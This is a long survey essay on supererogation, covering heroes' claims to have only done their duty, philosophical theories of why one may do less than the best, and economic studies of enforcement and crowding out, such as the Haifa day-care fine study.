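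Archer's *Heroic Supererogation* quotes rescuers from the Oliners' interviews, one of whom began, "I could not stand by". Many said they could never have forgiven themselves for refusing, and many reported a strong inner satisfaction. The interviews took place some forty years after the events, when rescuers had had plenty of time to settle on an account of themselves, and the Oliners could not question those whom the Nazis had killed. Heyd's *Can Virtue Ethics Account for Supererogation?* (2015) notes that research on rescuers has found very mixed motives, including religion, politics and personal acquaintance. Rescuers do tend to share a modesty about what they did.

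The psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon studied lifelong commitment in *Some Do Care* (1992). They consulted scholars and religious leaders about what makes a moral exemplar, collected nominations, and interviewed 23 Americans at length. These included Suzie Valdez, who devoted her life to feeding the poor of Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and Virginia Durr, a civil rights activist who said of her commitment that "there were no choices to make". The exemplars acted with little hesitation or doubt. They did not see themselves as sacrificing their own interests, because over many years their moral and personal goals had become hard to tell apart.

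Colby and Damon had no comparison group, so they could not show that exemplars differ from other people in this respect. In 2011, Jeremy Frimer and colleagues interviewed 25 winners of a national award for volunteering and 25 people of similar backgrounds, and found that the award winners had more often combined their own ambitions with concern for others. Neither study can show whether this outlook leads people to do good or whether decades of doing good produce it.

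### The heroism paradox

People who do heroic things often deny that they did anything beyond their duty. John Weidner helped Jews escape from the Nazis and endured severe beatings by the Gestapo. When an interviewer asked whether he had done something extraordinarily good, he answered, "Absolutely not. I did my duty. That is all."

Archer and Ridge (2015), in *The Heroism Paradox*, developed a puzzle out of such remarks. Their example is Daniel Inouye, a US Army lieutenant who in April 1945 led an attack on a German-held ridge in Italy. He destroyed two machine-gun posts, went on fighting after a grenade shattered his right arm, and refused evacuation. He later said that he had had "my job, my obligation and my mission to accomplish". Now imagine Wise Inouye, who did exactly the same but correctly believes that it was more than his duty. Archer and Ridge find four claims about the two men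 plausible:

1. Wise Inouye is not more virtuous overall than Inouye.
2. Wise Inouye has more moral wisdom, which is a virtue.
3. The two men do not differ in any other virtue or vice.
4. If one person has more of some virtue than another, and they are otherwise equal in virtue and vice, that person is more virtuous.

These claims can't all be true, because the last three imply that Wise Inouye is the more virtuous man. Archer and Ridge give up the third. They suggest that Wise Inouye lacks some of the real Inouye's *moral depth*, the wholehearted identification with a cause that Colby and Damon found in their exemplars. The real Inouye cared so much about his men and his mission that he failed to see how much he was sacrificing, and so mistook a heroic act for a duty. Archer and Ridge don't think Wise Inouye lacks modesty, because he need not be smug.

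This is plausible as psychology, but a third lieutenant could be as devoted as Inouye and still know that nobody could have demanded so much of him. He would create no paradox, since it seems right to call him the best of the three. Inouye is a slightly awkward example because he was an officer under orders and part of what he did was his duty, so Weidner is a clearer one.

### Who is mistaken?

Archer and Ridge think that heroes are wrong about their duty and the rest of us are right. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, Arridge (2025) raises two objections to explaining away heroes' testimony that they only did their duty. If heroes say this out of modesty without believing it, they are lying, which would be odd for such people. And if virtue is a kind of moral expertise, it is strange for that expertise to include being wrong about morality. The second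 objection has less force against Archer and Ridge, because they think the error results from a virtue but is not part of it. Similarly, a man's loyalty can be a virtue even if it leads him to overlook his friends' faults.

Other philosophers believe heroes who say they only did their duty. According to Archer, Susan Hale and Stephen Finlay both argue that heroes are likely to judge duty more accurately than onlookers do, so acts like Weidner's were duties after all. The villagers of Le Chambon in occupied France, discussed in Annas's *Virtue and Heroism* (2015), sheltered fugitive Jews despite severe risks, so such conduct is not confined to a few extraordinary individuals. But heroes rarely blame people who did less. If we trust Weidner about his own duty, it's hard to see why we should ignore heroes' reluctance to say that everyone else had the same duty. Arridge adds that small kindnesses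 also seem optional. Buying a lonely neighbour who loves lions an expensive painting of one might cheer him up, but you do nothing wrong by not buying it.

A third answer is that both sides are right, because heroes owe more than other people do. *Morality Demands More Of You The Better You Are* (Arridge 2025), a paper version of one of the thesis's chapters, starts from a common view that the cost to oneself can make it permissible to do less than the best. It adds the premise that selfless people care less about their own wellbeing the stronger their moral reasons are to sacrifice it. Its second premise is that the strength of people's reason to protect some part of their wellbeing depends partly on how much they care about that part.

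Suppose, as a rough illustration, that saving a child from a burning house gives anyone a reason of weight 60 to go in, while the danger gives an ordinary neighbour a reason of weight 80 to stay out, so he may stay out. A selfless neighbour cares much less about burns while a child is inside. If that lowers her reason for staying out to 40, it no longer justifies staying out, and she has to go in. This would solve the puzzle of Urmson's volunteer doctor, who feels he has a duty to volunteer but doesn't think anyone else has one.

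The argument's weak point is the premise about caring. People can care little about their own safety for reasons that have nothing to do with virtue. By the same reasoning, a depressed woman who thinks her life is worthless would have a weaker excuse for staying out of the fire than a cheerful one. Arridge distinguishes selflessness from self-abnegation, which is a vice, but the premise covers both. The premise also implies that a selfish man owes less because he is selfish. Arridge has a partial reply, since caring determines only part of a reason's strength, and a man who adores his shoes may still have to wade into Singer's pond. Andrew Flescher, who also thinks that heroes have greater duties, adds that everyone else has a duty to improve, so the selfish man gains less from being selfish.

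Some of the testimony may not be about duty. Raoul Wallenberg, the Swedish diplomat who rescued Jews in Hungary, said that he had "no choice". Archer mentions that such people may be reporting what Bernard Williams called a *moral incapacity*, meaning that, given their character, they could not bring themselves to do otherwise. This fits Wallenberg and Durr very well but fits Weidner badly, since he used the word "duty" and seems to have meant it.

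### Can anyone be more than virtuous?

If virtue consists in getting things right, it isn't obvious how anyone could do better than be virtuous. Aristotle thought that a person with the right attitude to anger gets angry at the right people, at the right time and to the right degree. Staying calm at an outrage is a fault, but so is raging about it for a week, so going past the right amount is not an extra achievement.

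In his 2013 essay "Supererogation and Virtue", Roger Crisp concluded that Aristotle leaves no room for acts beyond duty. Either courage requires going into a fire, in which case staying out is a failing, or the danger is too great and going in is rash. According to Heyd, Crisp writes of a "duty to be angry" and finds Aristotle closer to Luther and Calvin than to the Catholic doctrine of counsels. Crisp suggests that we should tolerate people who can't manage the difficult acts that duty requires, without implying that they may omit them.

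Heyd also thinks that virtue ethics can't accommodate conduct beyond duty, but for a different reason. The idea makes sense only by contrast with a duty that the act exceeds, and virtue ethics doesn't use that contrast. He thinks Crisp is too strict in treating Aristotle's virtues as duties. Anscombe would agree, since she held that Aristotle had no general term for the morally forbidden. Heyd does point to one virtue that belongs only to a few, *magnificence*, which requires wealth because it means spending money on a grand scale. He doubts that Aristotle would recognise a similarly grand form of courage in people who throw themselves on grenades, because anyone can get the training that courage depends on.

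The American philosopher Rebecca Stangl proposed a way to fit acts beyond duty into virtue ethics in her 2016 article "Neo-Aristotelian Supererogation". She defines such an act as one that is virtuous overall and that the person could have omitted, or replaced with something less virtuous, without acting viciously. Running into the fire is brave and kind, while phoning and waiting is less so but shows no vice. Because her definition uses only the terms virtue and vice, it avoids Heyd's objection about the missing contrast. It works only if a person can fall short of the most virtuous act without acting viciously. Aristotle gives her some support, because he says that we blame people who miss the mean by a lot but not those who miss it by a little. Crisp could read the same passage as a call to overlook small faults, and the passage doesn't settle which reading is right.

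### Asking, choosing and training

Even if duty grows with virtue, no legislature could write such a duty into law. A court would have to find out how much the defendant cared about her own safety, and every defendant would have a reason to seem selfish. Selfless people may hold themselves to a higher standard, as Weidner did, but they would have to enforce it themselves.

Colby and Damon's exemplars acquired their outlook gradually, often through work they had already taken on, which fits Aristotle's belief that character comes from practice. Parents and teachers can therefore encourage this outlook. Institutions can also look for it when recruiting. A fire brigade can choose applicants with steady nerves, train them, and only then require them to enter burning buildings. Heyd likewise argues that doctors have no duty to volunteer for war zones, but those who do must go on treating patients.

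People can also ask for help instead of demanding it. Most of the Oliners' rescuers began by saying yes to a request, though few people would think a stranger had a right to be hidden in their attic at the risk of their own lives. Praise may also encourage others to help, although people sometimes resent those who do more than their share.

Heyd thinks that someone who meets every duty but never does more has a defect of character, though not a blameworthy one. Other people may admire him less and may prefer to ask someone else to be their child's guardian.

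## Why one may do less than the best: theories of permission, 1982 to 2026

Heyd finds something lacking in people who meet every duty and never do more. Such people can exist only if duty sometimes requires less than the best. The paradox of supererogation is that it is hard to explain why duty should ever require less. Some philosophers conclude that it never does. Others have tried to work out exactly when a person may choose the worse of two acts. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a formula for deciding this, which philosophers have debated.

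### Denying that anything lies beyond duty

Susan Hale believes heroes who say they only did their duty, and she denies that any act goes beyond it. Fritts and Miller deny it too, arguing mainly that their view is simpler. On their account, "ought" has one meaning. The more moral reason we have to do something, the more we ought to do it, and the act we have most moral reason to do is our duty. Anyone who believes in conduct beyond duty has to draw the line for duty below the top of this scale and explain why it falls there, not a little higher or lower. Fritts and Miller doubt that anybody could know where it falls. They think that when two theories explain the moral facts equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true.

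Their opponents will say that the two theories don't explain the facts equally well, because most people are convinced that they may sometimes do less than the best. Fritts and Miller answer that people would probably believe this even if it were false. People overrate themselves in most things, including their morals. Psychologists have found that people who have behaved well, or only imagined doing so, tend to behave worse afterwards. People also judge themselves against their neighbours, so if everyone falls far short of duty, they will come to think that duty requires only what the average person does.

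Fritts and Miller also explain why we admire some acts more than others without calling any of them optional. Suppose a woman carelessly misses her flight and lands at two in the morning instead of eight in the evening, and her sister still drives out to fetch her. The philosopher Rebecca Stangl objected that the sister's act is better than it would have been had the flight been on time, and that this shows she goes beyond what she owes. Fritts and Miller reply that fetching the traveller was the best thing to do in either case, and that the night drive is more admirable only because it is more selfless.

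Fritts and Miller's view is less harsh than act consequentialism because they don't assume that the best act is always the most efficient one. An hour spent tutoring a struggling pupil may be as good as an hour's wages sent to a malaria charity. But the argument from simplicity goes further than they want. *Scalar* utilitarianism ranks acts as better or worse without calling any of them required, so it needs no line between required and optional acts. To resist it, Fritts and Miller would have to say that we need the idea of duty to explain why a neighbour who watches a fire and phones nobody has done wrong. But if they rely on ordinary judgements like this one to keep duty in the theory, they also have a reason to limit it.

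### Rawls's exemption and Scheffler's formula

The most natural explanation of why duty has limits is that some good acts require too great a sacrifice from the person who does them. The American philosopher John Rawls gave this explanation in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the passage Benn quotes, Rawls says that we are normally required to do such acts, but are released if they involve considerable loss or risk to ourselves. This fits the house fire, but it considers only the loss to the person acting and leaves out how much good the act would do. If the neighbour could stop the fire from destroying a whole town by badly burning his hands, the burns would still be a considerable loss, yet it is hard to believe that he would be permitted to refuse.

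Scheffler compared the loss with the good at stake. He called his rule an *agent-centred prerogative*, and philosophers also speak of *agent-relative permissions*, meaning permissions to do less than the best because of what the best would cost oneself or those close to one. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), found Scheffler's wording garbled and restated the rule. I may do what suits me instead of what is best if

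loss to others ≤ M × gain to me

where M is the number of times as heavily as other people's interests I may count my own. If M is 1, the rule is act consequentialism, and if M has no limit, it is egoism.

Suppose M is 10 and a woman can help a neighbour only by missing a concert, which would lower her wellbeing by 3 units. She may count her loss as anything from 3 to 30.

| Neighbour's gain from her help | Act consequentialism | Scheffler's rule, M = 10 |
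|---|---|---|
| 2 | She must go to the concert | She must go to the concert |
| 20 | She must help | She may do either |
| 30 | She must help | She may do either |
| 31 | She must help | She must help |

In the two middle rows she may help because the rule allows her to count her loss at more than its real size but does not require her to. The rule therefore leaves room for conduct beyond duty, which act consequentialism does not.

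An M of 10 is still demanding. Suppose the man across the street is certain to save the child if he goes into the burning house, but has a 5 per cent chance of dying. Multiplied by ten, his risk counts as half a life, which is less than the child's, so he must go in. He may stay outside only if the risk is at least 10 per cent, but most people would excuse him at 5 per cent. Raising M to 100 would excuse him at 1 per cent, but it would also let him refuse to bear a headache to spare fifty other people the same headache.

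No single value of M therefore seems to fit every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers let M rise with the size of the loss. It might be 5 for a headache and 20 or 30 for losing one's legs or one's life. Some losses, such as being tortured to death, may be so terrible that no amount of good could make accepting them a duty.

The formula also doesn't stop demands from piling up. With M at 10, Ruth owes £24,000 of her £40,000, as she does under Weber's ratio of 10. Applying the formula to her life as a whole doesn't help, because if each of her payments does at least ten times as much good as it costs her, so do all of them together. A fixed limit on lifetime sacrifice would help, but once she reached it she would not have to spend even £1 to save a drowning child. The philosopher Theron Pummer defends a better proposal, which lets M rise with what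 a person has already given up. M might also fall for people who have wrongly favoured themselves for years. The encyclopedia suggests that this may motivate people who retire from well-paid careers to "give back".

Kagan also noticed that the formula ignores whether I cause the loss to others or only let it happen. Most people think they don't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Any M large enough to allow this would also allow someone to kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler could not reply that killing is worse than letting die, because he rejected separate prohibitions on harming people. Anyone who wants the permission has to add such prohibitions, and then decide whether one's own interests can ever count against them. Many people think you may kill an innocent man who is falling off a cliff and will crush you, but few think you may throw a bystander in front of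 a runaway trolley to save yourself. It is hard to explain why saving your own life would justify killing in the first case but not in the second.

### What justifies the permission?

Scheffler based his justification on the fact that everyone sees the world from a personal point of view, in which their own projects matter out of proportion to their impartial value. He argued that morality should take account of this, and that one reasonable way to do so is to free people from the demand that they always do what is best.

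Kagan agreed that people care about their projects in this way, but a consequentialist can also take account of this by counting how much it hurts to give a project up. He did not see why people's partiality towards themselves should permit them to act on it. Something is not permissible just because people will do it anyway. If it were, the same reasoning would support egoism, because many people's partiality has no limit as neat as M.

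Kagan suggested two better starting points, though he wasn't sure that either would work. One is that a requirement hardly anyone could be moved to obey might not be a genuine requirement. The other is that valuable things like friendships and commitments may need some freedom from impartial calculation to exist at all. Woollard has since argued that our bodies, time and money would not really be ours if we had to give them up whenever someone else would gain slightly more. Frances Kamm holds that people who always had to do what is best would matter only as means to the best outcome.

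In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan asked whether such arguments justify the permission to do less than the best or only restate it in grander terms. Woollard's argument seems to do a little more than restate it, since most people accept for other reasons that their bodies belong to them. But ownership alone shows only that nobody may take my kidney, not that I may keep it while someone dies.

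Kagan's case also depends on who bears the burden of proof. He argued that every moral view includes some duty to promote the good, and that people who want to limit this duty must justify the limit. But his opponents don't have to accept an unlimited duty. Singer's pond example shows that we must save a drowning child even if it muddies our clothes. Someone who accepts only this duty is not making an exception to a larger one, because Kagan has not yet established the larger one. Still, Kagan is right that "it would be too much to ask" is a conclusion that needs a reason.

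### How opposed reasons can leave a choice

Kagan's other challenge is to explain how the permission could work. Suppose a woman badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, an example he took from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Her ambition gives her a reason to practise that other people don't share, and strangers' needs give her a reason to stop and help. She seems to have no choice, whichever reason is stronger. If it is the reason to help, she has to help, and if it is the reason to practise, it is mysterious how she could be free to help.

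Heyd had claimed that reasons of these two kinds cannot be compared in strength. On this view, the pianist may choose, but she may also go on practising while a child drowns outside her window. If the reasons can't be compared, making one much stronger should not make them comparable.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that the reasons can be compared only roughly, so in a wide band of cases neither outweighs the other. This leaves us a choice within that band and a duty outside it. But the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka and his co-author Esther Shubert doubt that our freedom to keep something for ourselves depends on moral weights being imprecise. It would be strange to lose that freedom because we learned that the weights were exact.

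Horgan and Timmons think that some reasons recommend an act without tending to require it. In their example, Olivia invites her widowed neighbour to a baseball game, and she thinks of this as nice to do, not as required. This describes small kindnesses well, but Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz point out that it cannot explain why great sacrifices are optional, because people must sometimes help. If reasons to help never required anything, nobody would have to save a hundred children even when doing so took no effort.

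### Portmore's two weighings and the permission with its own weight

In 2003, Douglas Portmore proposed weighing a person's reasons twice, first the moral reasons alone and then all reasons together. He held that you may morally do whatever either weighing supports. Suppose you can give 10 units of good to someone else or keep 9 for yourself. Your moral reasons favour giving the 10, but all your reasons together, including your non-moral reason to look after yourself, favour keeping the 9, so you may do either. The view also gives the right result for smaller gifts, since a loss that excuses you from giving 10 also excuses you from giving 8.

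But giving the 10, though now morally fine, goes against the balance of your reasons, which makes generosity irrational. In later work Portmore replied that we should assess whole plans before single acts. You can volunteer at a food bank today and relax tomorrow, or relax today and volunteer tomorrow. Both plans strike a reasonable balance, so either choice is rational today. But a soldier who dies to save two strangers cannot restore the balance later, and Portmore accepts that his sacrifice is irrational. A life spent giving everything away is also irrational on this view, although almost every gift in it is rational on its own.

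Other philosophers, including Hurka and Shubert, give the permission a weight of its own. It only stops a reason from becoming a duty, without recommending any act. They compare it to friction, which can keep an object from moving but can't push it. If your permission to keep the 9 is strong enough to block a duty to give 10, it also blocks a duty to give 8. Because it never counts in favour of keeping the 9, giving the 10 is still the better act and isn't irrational. Scheffler's M fits this description, since it measures how strong a duty the permission can block.

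I think this account, whatever its origin, handles the pianist best, though it is not free of difficulties.

It lets her practise or help but still requires her to save the drowning child. One difficulty is that it leaves out any special reason to look after yourself. A man who ruins his health for nobody's benefit has been foolish, but on this account his only fault is failing in a general duty to promote good. Adding a separate reason of self-interest would fix this, but if that reason were strong enough, generous people would once more be acting against reason.

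Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz try to explain where the permission to do less than the best comes from. The fact that a kidney is yours is no argument for keeping it, but it helps justify keeping it. They trace this to a right that you hold against yourself and can waive, so your kidney is off limits unless you decide to give it. This answers the objection that ownership only stops other people from taking the kidney, but it relies on rights against oneself, which some philosophers consider incoherent.

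### Giving up more than others gain

A woman with a bad back gives her guest the good mattress, although she would gain 10 units of comfort from it and her guest gains only 9. Intuitively, she has done nothing wrong, but act consequentialism implies that she has, because she could have produced more good by keeping it. Philosophers call her freedom to do this an *agent-sacrificing* permission.

Scheffler's formula doesn't provide it, as the top row of the concert table shows. A permission based on how much people care about their own projects can't easily explain why they may count those projects for less. Portmore does better because he holds that moral reasons concern only other people's good. The woman's moral reasons then favour giving the mattress away, and she may act on them. But this means that her own comfort has no moral importance for her, which is controversial.

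If permissions have their own weight, we can add one that allows people not to promote their own good. This may be too easy, since the theory gains a new part for each new judgement it has to fit. The permission also needs a limit, because it is a mistake to give up a leg to save a stranger's hat. The limit may depend on who benefits. If you may give up 2 units of your own good for every unit a stranger gains, perhaps you may give up 3 or 4 for every unit your child gains.

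### Two children and a collapsing building

In 2017 Joe Horton (not the Horton who wrote about fair shares) described a case that makes trouble for most theories of permission. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both by letting it crush your arms. Two claims seem true:

1. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice.
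2. You may not save only one, because saving the other as well would cost you nothing more.

If both are true, then someone who is not going to save both children seems obliged to let both die, because saving neither is permissible and saving only one is wrong. Horton called this the *All or Nothing Problem*. He imagined a rescuer who is a bad person and dislikes one of the children. If she would give her arms to save the other child but not to save both, it would be appalling to tell her to save neither.

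Parfit (1996) had already discussed a case with this structure. He compared doing nothing with making a great sacrifice to save one of a stranger's arms, then added the option of saving both arms with the same sacrifice. Many charitable gifts are similar. A donor may be free to keep £100, but if she gives it to a charity that saves one person when another charity would save two, the argument implies that she should have kept the money.

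Fritts and Miller see no problem, because they think only saving both is permissible, saving one is next best, and doing nothing is worst. On this view, every passer-by has a duty to give up both arms.

Horton appealed to the justifications people can reasonably offer for refusing a sacrifice. This suggests that a rescuer who is willing to lose her arms can't use that loss to justify leaving both children to die. She would then have to save both, while a passer-by who is unwilling to make the sacrifice may walk away. Awkwardly, her willingness to make a sacrifice for one child would reduce her options.

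Theron Pummer's article *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* solves the problem with *conditional permissions*. Saving only one child is wrong, but it is permissible given that you are not going to save both. In that case you may save one or do nothing, so you are not required to do nothing.

Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz reach a similar result by giving each act three scores, for how strongly reasons favour it, how strongly they tend to require it, and how far the person can justify choosing it.

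| | Save neither | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Requiring | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Justifying | 15 | 5 | 10 |

An act is wrong if its justifying score is lower than some other act's requiring score. Saving one child is wrong because its justifying score is 5 and the requiring score for saving both is 10. Saving neither is permissible because keeping your arms raises its justifying score to 15. But saving one has a higher favouring score than saving neither, so it is better. Horton's unwelcome conclusion rests on the assumption that a permissible act is always a better choice than a wrong one, and the scores show that a theory can consistently deny this.

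It still sounds odd that someone who gave up her arms to save a child did wrong while someone who walked away did not, but it sounds less odd if we ask what each of them deserves. The rescuer deserves admiration for her sacrifice and reproach for leaving another child she could have saved without losing anything more, while the person who walked away deserves neither.

### Caution instead of sacrifice

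Rawls's explanation is a version of what philosophers call the *sacrifice view*, on which an act goes beyond duty because it demands too great a sacrifice to be required. Benn, by contrast, compares sacrifices only to sort acts that are already permissible, and she allows that duty itself may demand enormous sacrifices. Her account doesn't answer the paradox, because it assumes the permissions that the paradox puts in doubt.

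People who enjoy doing good are a problem for both accounts. If a kind man is happier serving soup at a shelter than staying at home, he sacrifices nothing by serving it, so kind people would have fewer chances than lazy ones to go beyond duty. Benn replies that we should leave out the pleasure people take in the goodness of what they do, and ask what someone with the same tastes who was only minimally decent would give up by spending the evening there. But if the man goes because his friends work there and he would otherwise be bored and lonely, the pleasure of their company counts, and he has not gone beyond the minimum.

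Eslami and Archer (2025), in *The Cautionary Account of Supererogation*, offered an alternative based on the work of Abu Ali Miskawayh, a Persian philosopher of the eleventh century. They claim that it can count kind acts that benefit the giver as going beyond duty, and that it easily explains why some sacrifices, far from being admirable, are not even permissible. The account has two parts. In many situations there is no exact amount of help that a person owes, only a range. And Miskawayh observed that people naturally tend to put their own interests first. Anyone who always does the least the range allows is in danger of slipping below it, while someone who errs on the side of helping stays well clear. On this account, an act goes beyond duty if

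- the person has a range of permissible acts to choose from,
- people have a natural tendency towards some kind of wrong that is relevant to the situation, and
- the act is further from that wrong than some of the other permissible acts.

In the house fire, phoning for help and running in are both permissible. Running in goes beyond duty because it is further from the common fault of favouring oneself. Running in to rescue a hat does not go beyond duty, because the danger is out of proportion to the good, so the act is not permissible.

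Alireza Kazemi raised three objections in 2025. The first is that the account gets the explanation backwards, since an act counts as cautious in this sense only because it is optional and admirable. The second is that the account can't explain why some cautious acts go beyond duty and others don't. If a further act of caution makes the difference, that act needs another to explain it, and so on without end. If something else makes the difference, caution isn't the explanation. The third is that a person can go beyond duty while being quite sure that she doesn't have to, which doesn't look like caution.

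Archer and Eslami replied in *A Defense of the Cautionary Approach to Supererogation* (March 2026) that we can check their three conditions without first deciding whether an act goes beyond duty. They also denied that caution is a separate act. When a football referee shows a red card for a foul because it involved excessive force, the force is a feature of the foul, not a second foul. Likewise, caution is a feature of some acts. A careful investor's caution is of a different kind because it doesn't meet the conditions. A person without doubts can still act in a way that is far from a common fault, whatever she thinks about the act and even if she doesn't share the fault.

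These replies succeed against Kazemi, but two problems remain. First, the account assumes a range of permissible acts, and most of the paradox is about how there can be such a range. Archer and Eslami answer that what we owe is often indeterminate, which is close to Parfit's imprecise weights and open to the same doubts. Second, the account makes going beyond duty depend on which faults people happen to have. In a species whose members naturally tended to ruin themselves for others, keeping a little more money for oneself would be the act furthest from the common fault, and so the one that went beyond duty. Archer and Eslami admit that their account is somewhat revisionary, because it treats going beyond duty as a generous way of fulfilling a larger duty to make others happy.

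### "Should" without "must"

In *Heroes and Jerks* (2026), the American philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that people sometimes should, for moral reasons, do good things that they are not required to do. If a friend asks whether to give a kidney to a stranger, one can answer, "You should, but you don't have to." Many philosophers would find this answer confused. They hold that some permissible acts are morally better than others, but that it is never true that we *should* choose one over another. Harman also argues that there are lousy things people should not do although they are not wrong. Lingering at a restaurant table while others wait might be one of them. She had earlier called such failures morally permissible mistakes.

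Her view gives "ought" and "should" more than one meaning, which Fritts and Miller consider a needless complication. But people do speak this way, and the distinction is useful, since a friend can give advice without claiming the right to reproach anyone who ignores it. The view also implies that if you should give the kidney, all things considered, then keeping it is a mistake. Some people will feel that a person who keeps both kidneys hasn't made a mistake of any kind.

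All these theories revise what morality requires. Naegeli (2023), in *Two Ways of Limiting Moral Demands*, contrasts such *intramoral* limits with *extramoral* ones, which leave the duty in place but reduce its authority. On an extramoral view, morality may require the neighbour to run into the fire, and he may reasonably decide not to. Extramoral limits seem to make intramoral ones less necessary, since excessive demands would lose their authority anyway. Naegeli argues that people can defend intramoral limits without showing that extramoral ones fail.

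An extramoral limit allows that the neighbour failed in a duty but had good enough reason to disregard it. This leaves open whether the other neighbours may reproach him. If they may, he gains little from the limit. If he deserves no reproach, even from himself, then on Mill's account he has not done wrong, and the limit is a limit on duty after all.

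## Fines, payments and the cost of enforcing good conduct, 1970 to 2026

A legislator who was not convinced by any of these theories of permission could still have practical reasons not to require generosity. Enforcement might cost more than it is worth, as Bentham said of severe laws against drunkenness. Compulsion might also make people stop wanting to be kind. Economists have worked out the argument about cost in some detail, and they have tested the worry about motives on parents who pick up their children late, blood donors and people due for a vaccine.

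### What law and conscience cost

*Law Versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct* (Shavell 2002) compares law and morality as sources of incentives. Law works mostly through the threat of penalties. Morality works through guilt and the disapproval of others when people act badly, and through praise and the pleasure of having done good when they act well.

Police, courts and prisons enforce laws, while morality depends on parents and teachers, who spend years getting children to feel bad about lying and hitting. Once they succeed, enforcement takes almost no further effort, because people punish themselves with guilt. But parents can teach only fairly simple rules this way, and nobody can revise those rules quickly, whereas a parliament can write a forty-page tax schedule and amend it the following spring.

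Courts can punish only what somebody detects and proves. Friends need less proof before they stop inviting a man who tells cruel jokes. He always knows what he said, so he can feel guilty even if nobody else finds out, but the guilt may be mild, and some people feel none. Legal penalties are less certain but can be far heavier, up to life imprisonment. Shavell concludes that morality alone suits conduct where neither the temptation nor the harm is great, such as everyday manners, and that the law should reinforce morality where both are large, as with theft and violence.

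Suppose a thief gains £200 from a typical theft and would feel guilt as unpleasant as losing £50. Guilt alone won't stop him. If the police catch one thief in five, a fine of just over £750 will, because the average fine per theft, just over £150, and his guilt together outweigh the gain. Deterring a thief who feels no guilt would take a fine of over £1,000. Now suppose a man would get £2 worth of pleasure and £3 worth of guilt from making a cutting remark about a colleague. His guilt is enough to keep him quiet, so the state doesn't need to pay for enforcement.

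A town could still consider a law against unkind remarks for people who feel less guilt than he does. With invented figures, its yearly accounts might look like this:

| | Theft | Unkind remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Number without a law | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harm done by each | £500 | £10 |
| Number the law prevents | 80 | 500 |
| Harm prevented | £40,000 | £5,000 |
| Cost of police and courts | £20,000 | £15,000 |
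| Harm to innocent people, through fear and wrong verdicts | £2,000 | £5,000 |
| Result | £18,000 gain | £15,000 loss |

Theft can leave physical evidence, such as stolen goods in a garage. To judge an insulting remark, a court has to learn the tone, the history between the two people and what the speaker meant. It will often get this wrong, and residents who fear a complaint will also give up harmless jokes. Whether a law against such remarks is worthwhile depends on how much harm they do. If each remark did £100 of harm, the law would leave the town £30,000 better off. The importance of the amount of harm may be why many countries ignore single insults but punish a long campaign of harassment.

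The cost of enforcement explains much less about why laws don't demand great sacrifices. Suppose a law required every healthy adult who matched a dying patient to give up a kidney. Hospitals could identify the matches and keep the records, no court would have to study anyone's motives, and each transplant would save or greatly lengthen a life. Nearly everyone would still think the law monstrous, so their objection can't be that it would be expensive to enforce.

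### Titmuss and the gift of blood

In 1968 the British economists Michael Cooper and Anthony Culyer argued for paying blood donors. As the historian John Stewart recounts, they thought payment could be "both sensible and humane". Richard Titmuss, a professor of social policy in London, made the most famous case against this in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared Britain, where every donor was an unpaid volunteer, with the United States, which depended mostly on paid donors. He argued that American hospitals got worse blood, because a donor who needs money has a reason to hide an infection or a drug habit. He also argued that they wasted more blood and spent more on each unit. He thought giving to strangers was morally better than selling to them, and feared that a market would leave people less free to give.

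Economists later used the term *crowding out* for cases in which a reward or penalty weakens people's other reasons for doing something, so that they do less of it. They usually credit Titmuss with predicting that payment would reduce the supply of blood. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, say that he predicted no such fall and that his argument was about quality, cost and moral value. He did cite a Soviet survey in which only 72 per cent of donors said they would keep giving if payments stopped. But the survey recorded only what donors expected to do after payments ended, and his critics complained that he had little evidence.

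Even so, the book was influential. Healy says in *Last Best Gifts* that it helped shift the American supply of whole blood to volunteer donors. In 1975 the World Health Assembly urged every country to rely on unpaid donors, and the World Health Organization still held that position in 2009. However, only 49 of the 124 countries it surveyed had met the standard by 2006.

### A fine for late parents

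The best-known test of crowding out used a fine. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The fine ended at the start of the seventeenth week. The averages below come from the published figures for each centre.

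| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four other centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. Perhaps parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy cheaply, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Or perhaps parents took the fine as a sign that nothing worse than losing 10 shekels would happen. The contract did not cover lateness, so before the fine they might have feared losing their child's place.

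Only the explanation about favours involves a spoiled motive. It does not by itself explain why parents didn't go back to treating the teacher's time as a favour in the last four weeks, after the fine ended. To account for this, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) got the same result in ten centres over eighteen weeks, this time recording each family separately. They report that lateness rose most among the families who had already been late most often. This counts slightly against the idea that the fine destroyed a strong sense of duty, because the most punctual families, who presumably felt the duty most, changed least.

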